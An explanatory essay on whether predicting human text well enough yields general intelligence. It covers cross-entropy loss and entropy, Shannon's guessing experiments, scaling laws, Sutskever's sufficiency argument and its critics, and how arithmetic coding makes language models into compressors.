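# Prediction, compression and general intelligence: whether predicting human text well enough is enough

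## What it means to predict text well

A large language model is a computer program trained on enormous collections of human writing to predict text. Its predictions improve as developers make it larger and train it on more writing. ChatGPT and its rivals all began as predictors of this kind. Some proponents of building ever larger models conclude from this trend that good enough prediction of human-generated data is enough for general capability. This is the sufficiency argument. They reason that people produced the text while thinking and talking about the world, so a program that predicts it well enough must have captured a great deal about those people and that world, and general intelligence should come with it. Much of the dispute is over what "good enough" means, which is definite only once prediction has a unit of measurement.

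### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

Language models usually process text as tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, rather than letter by letter. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, and the cuts differ between models and between kinds of text. For the small open model OLMo 2 1B, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, counted an average of 4.79 characters per token on English web pages and 3.93 on a corpus of old poetry.

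Given some text, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For OLMo 2 1B, these are 100,278 numbers that sum to one. After the words "she locked the", a model might put 0.5 on "door" and 0.1 on "gate", and spread the rest over all the other tokens, including implausible ones. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. Mathematically, the model is a conditional probability distribution, $q(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$.

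The model computes these probabilities from its parameters, which are adjustable numbers set during pretraining. OLMo 2 1B has about a billion of them. The training software takes a passage from a large corpus, runs the model at each position, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received more probability. It then repeats this with another passage. The Allen Institute for AI, which built OLMo 2 1B, pretrained it on 4 trillion tokens. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it can be awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with three more questions, because many documents do.

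Post-training turns a base model into a usable system. The Allen Institute post-trained OLMo 2 1B first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses of which one was preferable, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could verify. Post-training also changes what the model predicts. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restricts its main comparison to base models because a fine-tuned model no longer gives the next-token distribution for arbitrary text, only for exchanges of query and response.

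### Loss, entropy and excess loss

Pretraining lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. At each position in a text, the model gives some probability $q$ to the token that actually comes next, and the loss at that position is $-\log_2 q$ bits. This is 0 bits if the token received probability 1, 1 bit if it received 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 3 bits for 1/8. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens, so a three-token text whose tokens received 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a loss of (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 bits per token. A lower loss means better prediction, and the loss also measures how far the text could be compressed with the model's help.

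Papers often use natural logarithms and report loss in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Differences in tokenizers make losses harder to compare than differences in units do. Suppose one model has a loss of 3 bits per token and another 3.5, but the first model's tokens average 4 characters and the second's average 5. The first then uses 0.75 bits per character and the second only 0.70, so the second predicts better despite its higher loss per token. Huang and colleagues therefore compared models in bits per character, dividing the total number of bits by the number of characters in the text. They also gave every model the same amount of preceding text, 1,900 tokens, because more context makes prediction easier.

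Text is partly unpredictable, so no predictor can bring the loss to zero. Suppose that in some large pile of party invitations the words "please bring a" precede "bottle" three times in four and "dish" one time in four. A model that gives each word 1/2 pays 1 bit every time. A model that gives exactly 3/4 and 1/4 averages 0.81 bits, and nothing can do better. A model that gives "bottle" 0.9 and "dish" 0.1 averages 0.94, because the occasional dish now costs more than 3 bits; too much confidence raises the loss as surely as too little. The 0.81 bits here is the entropy of the source, the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach on this kind of text. Whatever a model loses above that is its excess loss. With $p$ for the true probabilities and $q$ for the model's,

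$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) \;=\; -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x) \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

or, in words, loss = entropy + excess loss. The last term, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

Anyone with a model and some fresh text can estimate the left-hand side. The two terms on the right are harder to estimate because nobody knows $p$. For human writing, $p$ is an idealisation that treats everything people might write as the output of one random process, with definite odds for each next word. A measured loss of 3 bits is compatible with an entropy of 2.9 bits and a nearly perfect model, or with an entropy of 2 bits and a model that could still improve a lot.

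### Looking for the floor

Before any computer could predict English well, Claude Shannon tried to estimate its entropy by having a person predict it. In the experiment he reported in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951), the subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with the space counted as a twenty-seventh letter. After a wrong guess, the subject learned the right letter and went on. In one passage of 129 letters, the subject guessed 89 correctly, and most of the errors fell at the beginnings of words and syllables. In a second version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Of 102 letters, the subject got 79 on the first try and 8 on the second.

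Those counts can be used to estimate the entropy of the text. An identical twin of the subject, who would guess in exactly the same order, could recover the whole passage from the list of guess counts (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, ...) alone. The list therefore contains the same information as the passage and has the same entropy. A list made up mostly of ones has low entropy. Shannon used the frequency of each count to derive upper and lower bounds on the entropy, though he proved the lower bound only for a guesser who always names letters in order of their true probability.

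Shannon then took a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson to measure how the bounds fall as the subject knows more of the preceding text. With no knowledge of English, each letter from a 27-symbol alphabet carries about 4.76 bits. Knowing the letter frequencies reduces this to 4.03. When the subject knew the 100 preceding letters, he guessed the next one on the first try in 80 of 100 cases, which gave bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon put the figure for ordinary literary English at "something of the order of one bit per letter". This estimate rested on only a hundred guessed letters, and he warned about sampling error. He also expected the figure to depend more on the type of text as the context grew longer.

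A language model can now take the human subject's place. It outputs probabilities directly and can process a million tokens without tiring. Its loss, in bits per character, is an upper bound on the entropy, because excess loss cannot be negative. In *LLMZip*, Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) ran Meta's LLaMA-7B on a stretch of Wikipedia text and obtained 0.71 bits per character, well under Shannon's upper bound. They suspected that the model had been trained on the articles, which would make the figure too low, because a model can easily predict text it has memorised, even if similar text is hard to predict. The figure rose to 0.84 on a collection of Texas legends newly released by Project Gutenberg, though the book dates from 1924, so some of it may also have been in the training data. With only the previous 31 tokens of the book as context, the model needed 1.09 bits per character,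 compared with 0.84 when it had 511.

A larger, newer model does not necessarily give a lower entropy estimate, because different kinds of English have different entropies. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories and measured 2.56 nats per token. At the usual three or four characters per token, that is roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate. They found lower rates for children's stories and higher ones for poetry.

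Scheibner and colleagues played Shannon's game with four models on contexts of up to about 10,000 characters, a hundred times longer than his. On web text and Wikipedia pages, the bits per character were still falling at the longest contexts, while on poems they seemed to level off. The physicist Wolfgang Hilberg proposed in 1990 that the entropy per character of a text might shrink toward zero as the text gets longer. The new curves are consistent with that, though they fall much more slowly than an extrapolation from short texts would suggest. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data. There is a minimum number of bits per character for a given kind of text and length of context, but researchers have only found upper bounds on it, and those bounds keep falling.

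### Scaling laws

Once researchers could measure loss, they could plot it against what they spend on a model: its number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the amount of computation (compute, for short). The curves turned out to be remarkably regular. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such curves. The textbook form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

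where $C$ is model size, data or compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants estimated from training runs. The law is a summary of experiments and has no proof behind it; different regimes can have different slopes. Its practical value is that a laboratory can train small models, fit the curve, and forecast the loss of a model far too expensive to train twice.

The first systematic study came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of them at OpenAI. They trained models ranging from fewer than a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell as a smooth power law in parameters, data and compute alike, with each doubling of the parameters cutting it by about 5%. Their formula had no floor in it, although they noted that the curve would have to flatten before it reached zero. Two years later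 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and fitted

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size and the third the penalty for limited training. The constant $E$, they wrote, "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", which makes the other two terms an estimate of excess loss.

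The two studies reached different conclusions about how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both in equal proportion. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with the same compute, on a wide range of tests. Much of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues had worked mostly with very small models and a fixed training schedule and had left some parameters out of the count, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) recounts.

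Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, revised the floor in Chinchilla's formula, $E$, from 1.69 to 1.82 nats per token. They reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published plot and fitted the same formula again. The original fitting software had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed. For Chinchilla's own size and training data, the formula gives a loss above the floor of about 0.23 nats with the original constants and about 0.16 with the corrected ones, so the correction reduced the model's estimated excess loss by nearly a third.

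The Chinchilla formula adds the size penalty to the data penalty, which implies that a tenfold increase in data lowers the loss of a small model by exactly as much as that of a large one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested this on two large grids of training runs and found it false, because enlarging model and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The paper adds one constant to the formula, a power $k$ to which it raises the sum of the two penalties, and this cuts the forecasting error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of its tests. For runs much larger than any in the fit, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on the paper's own grid, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. At the scale of today's biggest training runs, the two formulas differ a hundredfold in the ratio of tokens to parameters that they recommend.

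Another reason developers have moved away from the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is that it only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A developer who expects heavy use will often train a smaller model for much longer, since it is cheaper to run. The composition of the data matters as well as the amount. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes "data mixing laws", which predict the loss on each kind of text from the proportions of web pages, books, code and other text in the training corpus.

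All of these laws predict the average number of bits per token well. The sufficiency argument depends on a much stronger claim, that pushing this average toward its floor brings general capability and not only better text prediction.

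## The sufficiency argument, premise by premise

The best-known version of this claim comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when it launched ChatGPT. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever replied that predicting tokens well requires understanding "the underlying reality" that produced them. He granted that prediction is a matter of statistics, but said that to compress the statistics of text, a system has to capture what in the world produces them. Much of that is people, who act as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas. "All of those could be deduced from next-token prediction," he said.

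Sutskever also put the case to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the transcript published in Thompson (2023), *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world" and says that the more accurately a model predicts text, the sharper its picture of what lies behind it. Part of his confidence came from a 2017 experiment at OpenAI. His colleague Alec Radford trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, 82 million of them according to Ball (2024), *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*. One of the network's artificial neurons tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had trained it to do that. Angry reviewers choose different words from happy ones, so knowing the mood helps predict the next character. Learning to predict text did uncover something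 about the writer here, but this was an easy case because a reviewer's mood affects much of the review.

Sutskever gave Huang a harder case, a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page the detective gathers everyone and announces that the name of the culprit is... and the model has to predict the next word. Sutskever said that a network that gets better at predicting that word must be understanding more of the book. Superficial habits do not get far here; as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) remark in *Why We Care About Understanding*, guessing "the butler" will not do. But a reader who knows the genre can beat chance without following the clues, by betting on the character who seems least suspicious. A whole novel also contains only one such word, which barely affects the average loss.

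Memory and genre help less in an example from *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the danger of superhuman AI. A physics student interviews an old professor, who thinks in silence before answering, and the transcript ends up on the internet. To predict the answer accurately, a program has to predict the silent thoughts, which means predicting how the professor will understand the question, what physics the professor knows and how he or she will apply it. The page concludes that if a program can predict a novel answer the first time it appears, it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

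The conclusion follows if "predict" means giving high probability to the content of the answer. But a program could predict most of the words, the grammar and the professor's manner of speaking and still get the physics wrong. The novel and professor examples both describe what would follow from extremely good prediction, and neither gives a reason to expect that any real program will predict that well.

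### The five premises

Written out in full, the sufficiency argument has five premises:

1. Minds and the world produce the text.
2. The best predictor must track whatever in them bears on the text.
3. A near-best predictor tracks nearly all of it.
4. Scaling gets models near enough to the best.
5. Users and developers can put what a model tracks to use across tasks.

Here, a predictor tracks something if its predicted probabilities vary with that thing as the true probabilities do. The five statements are different kinds of claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

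The premise that minds and the world produce the text is nearly self-evident. There are exceptions, such as random strings and text written by other programs, but they would matter only if they made up most of the corpus. New Savanna (2024), a blog, objects that Sutskever conflates people's thoughts with the world those thoughts are about. Writers are aware of the world, but the world itself is not in the tokens they use. Sutskever had partly answered this in his conversation with Huang, where he pointed out that models that have seen only text can still report that red is closer to orange than to blue. Information about colour enters writing slowly, but a model that reads trillions of words can pick up what a person, who hears perhaps a billion in a lifetime, could not learn from words alone. Text is therefore a slow source of knowledge about the world, and the blog's objection still holds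 for anything that leaves no trace in writing.

The claim that the best predictor must track whatever bears on the text is mathematical, and nearly a theorem. Suppose two novels are identical up to the last page except for one clue in chapter three, which raises the true probability that the gardener did it from 50% to 90%. A predictor with no excess loss gives the true probability for each novel, so its computation must depend on the clue. The same goes for any other fact that the text so far reveals and that affects what comes next. No experiment on an existing model could refute this, because no existing model is the best predictor. A critic can still question how much the claim shows about understanding, because an impossibly large table that listed the right probabilities for every possible text would satisfy it, and few people would say that the table understood anything.

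Whether a *near-best* predictor tracks nearly all of it is also a mathematical question, but the answer depends on the kind of text and on how close to the best the predictor is. Loss is an average over tokens, so a model can ignore something important with little increase in loss if it rarely affects the next word. A refutation would be a predictor with very small excess loss that missed something every generally capable system needs. Queloz and Beckmann's comparison shows how this might happen. Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could have shortened Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, and would have learned nothing about the planets. The stenographer is not a counterexample to the claim about the *best* predictor, because shorthand doesn't make the planets' movements any more predictable. But as a language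 model grows, some of the bits it saves may be like the stenographer's, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

The premise that scaling will make prediction good enough is an empirical bet. It would fail if the loss curves flattened too early, or if developers ran out of text first. Sutskever told Patel that the supply of data was still quite good but would run out one day, and that developers would then need other ways to improve their models. In a December 2024 conference talk, reported by New Savanna, he said that "pre-training as we know it will end". The bet is hard to settle even while the curves keep falling, because the entropy of human writing is unknown and nobody has said how small the excess loss above it would have to be.

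The last premise, that people can put what a model tracks to use, is also empirical. It would be false if models kept getting better at prediction without getting better at tasks, or if their probabilities reflected knowledge that no prompt or further training could bring out. Sutskever treated this as an open problem. He told Patel that a scaling law forecasts next-word accuracy and that "there is a whole separate challenge" in linking that accuracy to reasoning, a link he believed in but called complicated. Asked what would explain a disappointing economic impact by 2030, he named unreliability. In 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

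The examples of the novel and the professor illustrate what the best predictor must do, but that part of the argument needs the least support.

### Can a predictor surpass the people who wrote the text?

Patel worried that a system that only learns to predict people would end up no better than people. Sutskever answered that a sufficiently good base model could be asked what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. He argued that the model would have learned from ordinary people's data how characteristics shape behaviour, and could extrapolate to a combination of characteristics that nobody has, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

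This is a conjecture, and Sutskever presented it as one. A model might learn what separates a good answer from a mediocre one and go further in the same direction. It might equally produce what ordinary people *imagine* a very wise person would say, since their writing contains plenty of that.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, makes a tighter argument that does not depend on extrapolation. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list whose entries each give the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. The writer of such a list can pick 101 and 103, multiply them, and write "10403, 101, 103". A predictor reading from left to right sees 10403 first and must factor it to predict the rest. This is feasible for small numbers, but for primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer, although multiplying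 them still takes an instant. Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor can need more intelligence than whoever or whatever generated the text.

Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, and a news report records what happened that day, so predicting either takes foresight that its writer didn't need. A 2026 restatement, AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, gives the example of doctors who write case histories of a disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later has a fever, and the doctor notes both. A model that has to predict "fever" will at some point do better with a theory of the disease than with the knowledge that coughs and fevers often occur together. Similarly, people make mistakes without trying, but predicting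 *which* mistake someone will make requires knowing that person very well. Yudkowsky compares a model with an actress, who can play someone error-prone without being error-prone herself.

He summed up by calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Commenters on the essay challenged this claim. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the task can require more than human intelligence but denied that this reveals anything about what a trained model will learn. He argued that human brains also work to predict their sensory input, and that the unlimited version of that task is just as hard because it includes, for example, predicting the readings of the detectors at a particle collider. Some people even try to predict winning lottery numbers, and the impossibility of the task reveals little about their minds. What matters is how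 a system with limited resources allocates them. Kulveit thought a model would seldom benefit from working out someone's random errors in advance, and that the simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them.

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, made the same point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But winning a third of the games takes no skill, because random play does that too. The difficulty of perfect play is therefore weak evidence about the ability of a player who is far from perfect.

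The two sides were closer than this exchange suggests. When reviewers on the forum LessWrong reopened the dispute under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one of them took the contested sentence to mean only that the task leaves room to improve beyond human performance, as chess and calculating digits of pi do. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this. On that reading, his argument answers the objection that human text limits models to human ability. The reply to him also holds, because the absence of a limit does not by itself take a trained system past the human level. That still depends on the bet that scaling will bring models near enough to perfect prediction, which it will not do for text such as a list of large primes.

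A commenter called titotal asked how well a future GPT would play chess if its developers trained it only on games between humans. Titotal argued that it would mostly learn to model the psychology of players like Magnus Carlsen, and that Stockfish, a program built to win, would crush it. Tom Shlomi answered that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the training games name the winner before the moves, a user can type "white wins" and ask for the game. A good predictor will then favour each of white's moves in proportion to how often people play it multiplied by how often it leads to a win, which should produce better chess than the average game in the data. Shlomi expected superhuman chess from this method, but moves that people never play would still get almost no weight, so it is hard to say how far it could surpass the best players. Titotal replied that, with the same amount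 of computation, Stockfish already far exceeds every human while the GPT models of 2023 still made illegal moves.

### Predictors and simulators

Sutskever's imagined sage is a character that a prompt calls up, which fits a view of language models that the pseudonymous writer Janus set out in September 2022, just before ChatGPT. As Scott Alexander explains on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Janus argued that GPT was a simulator rather than any of the kinds of advanced AI that earlier writers on AI risk had expected: an agent with its own goals, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. GPT works out how a text unfolds according to the habits of language and genre, much as physics determines how events unfold according to physical law. It may play George Washington or Darth Vader within that text, but neither character is the model.

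Janus describes a user who asked a model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a clever one. The explanation is that the model was continuing a text both times, and only the second text had someone clever in it. If so, the model already had the knowledge needed for the better answer, and a model's everyday answers may understate what it can do. This is only an anecdote, though, and the better answer may have required nothing beyond what clever people had already written.

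Yudkowsky ends his essay by saying that GPTs are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors". He argues that a simulator would first have to infer whom to simulate, and he thinks this inference is most of the work. He adds that predicting how a flint axe will chip does not involve becoming a flint axe. One LessWrong reviewer complained that the essay establishes only that the training *task* is prediction, which leaves open what the trained model is.

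Christiano agreed that the models probably don't work by first identifying a person and then simulating that person, but he suspected that much of their ability comes from copying steps of human reasoning. He proposed testing this by asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately to predict what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, the model is copying human reasoning and is clever partly because it predicts people. In the limit, he expected the model instead to predict people well because it is clever. He also expected AI to transform the world long before that limit, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

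### "Just" a next-token predictor

Sceptics start from the same fact as Sutskever but draw the opposite conclusion. Ball's essay in The New Atlantis quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2023 that language models work on "'fossilized' outputs of human language" and cannot understand because they lack world models. Such sceptics expected diminishing returns, with models producing better and better statistical approximations of what people already know but making no further leap towards general intelligence.

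Ball rejects this view. He argues that prediction at sufficient scale has produced abilities that nobody designed, such as chess, fluency in many languages and an internal map of the Earth. He also concedes that models' regular false statements suggest that their picture of the world is flawed or poorly anchored. His evidence therefore counts against Marcus's claim that there are no world models at all, but it doesn't settle how much of the world the models track. Later progress has weakened the forecast of diminishing returns. By the summer of 2026, AGI Friday was claiming that a week with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would get more done than a full-time junior software developer. But AI developers no longer train such systems on prediction alone, so their success cannot show that prediction was responsible.

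In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander says he thinks that calling an AI "just" a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with what it does. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about either. Within a lifetime, according to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself, which Alexander considers a close analogue of pretraining. A child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child who has learned this is really adding.

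His example from inside a language model is a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts where a line of text will end. They found that Claude represents its position in the line along twisted curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating those curves. This is literally next-token prediction, but the mechanism looks nothing like a table of which token usually follows which.

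Alexander's argument is a good answer to anyone who infers from the training objective that a model cannot be thinking, but it does not show that prediction suffices. If the objective does not determine what happens inside the model, proponents cannot infer understanding from it, just as Marcus cannot infer a lack of understanding. Alexander himself allows that people and models will differ in their algorithms, and that some of these differences may be important.

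### Strong and weak readings

On the strong reading of the sufficiency argument, a base model trained well enough on prediction will show general capability when suitably prompted, with no other training. On the weak reading, prediction supplies knowledge and abilities that other training then makes useful. People on both sides of the debate often shift between the two readings.

Sutskever's remark about the imagined sage leans towards the strong reading, since it involves only a smart base model and a question. His other remarks in March 2023 fit the weak one. He told Huang that pretraining teaches the network about the world, while later training communicates to it how to behave, and said of the later stage that "here we are not teaching it new knowledge". When Patel asked whether generative models were the paradigm that leads to AGI (artificial general intelligence), Sutskever said that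 they would go very far but were "not quite going to be the AGI form factor". He expected the next paradigm to combine them with older ideas.

The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book endorses the strong reading for a hypothetical predictor, the one that can anticipate the professor. It discusses real systems only briefly, saying that early models such as GPT-2 were pure predictors but "those days are over", because developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Yudkowsky writes in his essay that the mind he imagines, which can guess a stranger's next made-up word, is far beyond existing GPTs. One of the LessWrong reviewers called the question of what a model trained only on human text could do "academic in 2024".

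Ball comes closest to stating the weak reading plainly. He sees the written record as the foundation and reinforcement learning as increasingly responsible for what is built on it. One comparison he reports bears on Sutskever's claim that later training adds no knowledge. The base version of GPT-4 scored 90% on the Advanced Placement microeconomics exam and the version trained on human feedback scored 77%, though the two did about equally well on a broad set of tests. Training on human preferences evidently did not teach GPT-4 economics. Other kinds of later training seem to do more. He also reports that OpenAI improved a model's mathematics by having people grade each step of its reasoning and rewarding the good steps. It is not obvious whether this created an ability or brought out one the model already had.

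The weak reading is harder to test than the strong one. A base model that fails at a task under every prompt refutes the strong reading, but a defender of the weak reading can always reply that the right further training would have brought out the ability. To test the weak reading, researchers would have to give the same further training to models that differ in how well they predict text. If the better predictors gained no more from it than the worse ones, prediction would not be supplying what the further training uses.

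## When prediction and compression are the same thing

Sutskever treats predicting text and compressing it as the same activity, and in a precise sense he is right. A programmer can turn any model that predicts text into a file compressor whose output is at most two bits longer than the model's total loss on that text, measured in bits. The method, arithmetic coding, dates from the 1970s and works with any source of probabilities, from a table of letter frequencies to a large language model.

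### Arithmetic coding

Imagine a language with only two letters, A and B, and a model that always gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. A sender wants to transmit the string AAB in as few binary digits as possible. The receiver has the same model and knows that three letters are coming. The sender starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and narrows it with each letter. If the letter is A, the sender keeps the lower 80% of the current range, and if it is B, the upper 20%:

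- After the first A, the range is 0 to 0.8.
- After the second A, it is 0 to 0.64.
- After the B, it is 0.512 to 0.64.

The ranges of different three-letter strings never overlap, so any number between 0.512 and 0.64 identifies AAB. The sender looks for a short string of binary digits such that every binary fraction beginning with them falls in that range. The binary fraction 0.1001 equals 1/2 + 1/16, or 0.5625, and every fraction that begins with those four digits lies between 0.5625 and 0.625, so the message is 1001. Three digits are not enough, because 100 covers 0.5 to 0.625, which starts below 0.512, and 101 covers 0.625 to 0.75, which extends above 0.64.

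The receiver reverses the steps. The number 0.5625 is below 0.8, so the first letter is A. The range from 0 to 0.8 splits at 0.64, and 0.5625 is below that too, so the second letter is A. The next split is at 0.512, and 0.5625 is above that, so the last letter is B.

The final range is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 wide, which is the probability the model gave to the whole string. Each extra binary digit halves the range a message can specify, so a range of width 0.128 needs about $-\log_2 0.128 = 2.97$ digits. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this is also the sum of the model's losses on the three letters, 0.322 bits for each A and 2.322 bits for the B.

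The message took four digits instead of 2.97 because the sender has to round up to a whole number and then add one more digit to guarantee a fit. Four digits specify a range 1/16 wide, which is less than half the target range's width of 0.128, so the one that contains the target's midpoint must lie entirely inside the target. Rounding up adds less than one bit and the extra digit adds exactly one, so the overhead is under two bits.

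For AAB, this takes more digits than writing 0 for A and 1 for B, which would have taken only three. But the overhead is added only once per message, however long the message is. For a thousand letters drawn with these probabilities, the simple code takes 1,000 digits and arithmetic coding takes at most 724 on average. Arithmetic coding is shorter because each A carries only a third of a bit, while a code that treats letters separately must use at least one whole digit for each. In a test on real text, Valmeekam and colleagues compressed a batch of 100,000 tokens with LLaMA-7B. Arithmetic coding used 0.689 bits per character, almost exactly the model's loss of 0.688, while rounding each token up to a whole number of bits raised the figure to 0.82.

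A language model's probabilities change after every token, unlike the fixed 0.8 and 0.2, but the receiver can reproduce them by running the same model on the tokens it has already decoded. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) state in *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* that, in general, the expected length of the compressed text is at least the model's total loss and at most two bits more. A 500-token document on which a model averages 3 bits per token thus becomes a file of 1,500 to 1,502 bits. Excess loss is the number of extra bits a sender uses by relying on the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

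### A language model as a file compressor

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave this old equivalence its best-known modern statement in *Language Modeling is Compression* (2023). They combined Chinchilla and other models with arithmetic coding and tested them on a gigabyte each of text, images and audio. The text was enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 snapshot of English Wikipedia, which is also the test file for the Hutter Prize for compression. The images were small greyscale patches of photographs, which they fed to the models as strings with one character per pixel. The audio was recorded speech, converted in a similar way. A compression rate of 10% means that the compressed file is a tenth of the original size.

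| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

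Leaving the last column aside, Chinchilla compressed every kind of data best. It beat PNG, which is designed for images and reached 58.5%, and FLAC, which is designed for audio and reached 30.3%. (The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla lower rates than its results table does, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but both sets of rates beat PNG and FLAC.) The text result probably overstates how well the model compresses unfamiliar text, since its training data included Wikipedia. The image and speech results are more interesting, because Chinchilla was trained on text and the researchers think it unlikely that its training data included much of either.

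Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its input without any change to its weights. Chinchilla compressed each passage better as it got further into it. They trained the small Transformer in the table, a neural network of the same general type, on Wikipedia alone. It compressed other Wikipedia text well but more than doubled the size of the images, because it had learned to expect English and predicted image data very badly. Broad training had evidently taught Chinchilla something about sequences in general that the small model did not learn from narrow training, though Chinchilla is also far larger.

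The conversion also works in the other direction. If a compressor would encode a text in $\ell$ bits, one can treat it as having given that text the probability $2^{-\ell}$. To turn gzip into a text generator, Delétang and colleagues took a passage, added each possible next character in turn, and measured how much longer the compressed file became. With $\ell(x)$ for the compressed length of the passage so far, the probability of the next character $b$ is proportional to

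$$2^{\ell(x)-\ell(xb)}$$

so characters that add little to the file are likely. Drawing a character from these probabilities and repeating the procedure yields a continuation. After a passage on the House of Lords, gzip produced strings of jumbled letters, with scattered fragments of words, while Chinchilla 70B wrote plausible sentences about peers choosing their titles. Given the left halves of photographs, both produced incoherent right halves, but gzip's were much noisier.

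Gzip predicts text poorly partly because it compresses English poorly. It shrinks English to 32.3% of its original size, or about 2.6 bits per character, compared with 0.66 for Chinchilla, and no conversion can turn it into a good predictor. The method of looking one character ahead also contributes. Gzip saves space by pointing back to earlier strings of characters, and testing one character at a time misses a string that would take few bits to add as a whole.

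### Counting the weights

The last column of the table adds the size of the model to the compressed file, because the receiver needs the model to decompress it. Delétang and colleagues stored each parameter in two bytes, which makes Chinchilla 70B a 140-gigabyte file. Sending one gigabyte of Wikipedia with the model included takes 140 times as much space as sending the original. They also compressed the weights of a small model with gzip and LZMA2, which saved only about a tenth of the space.

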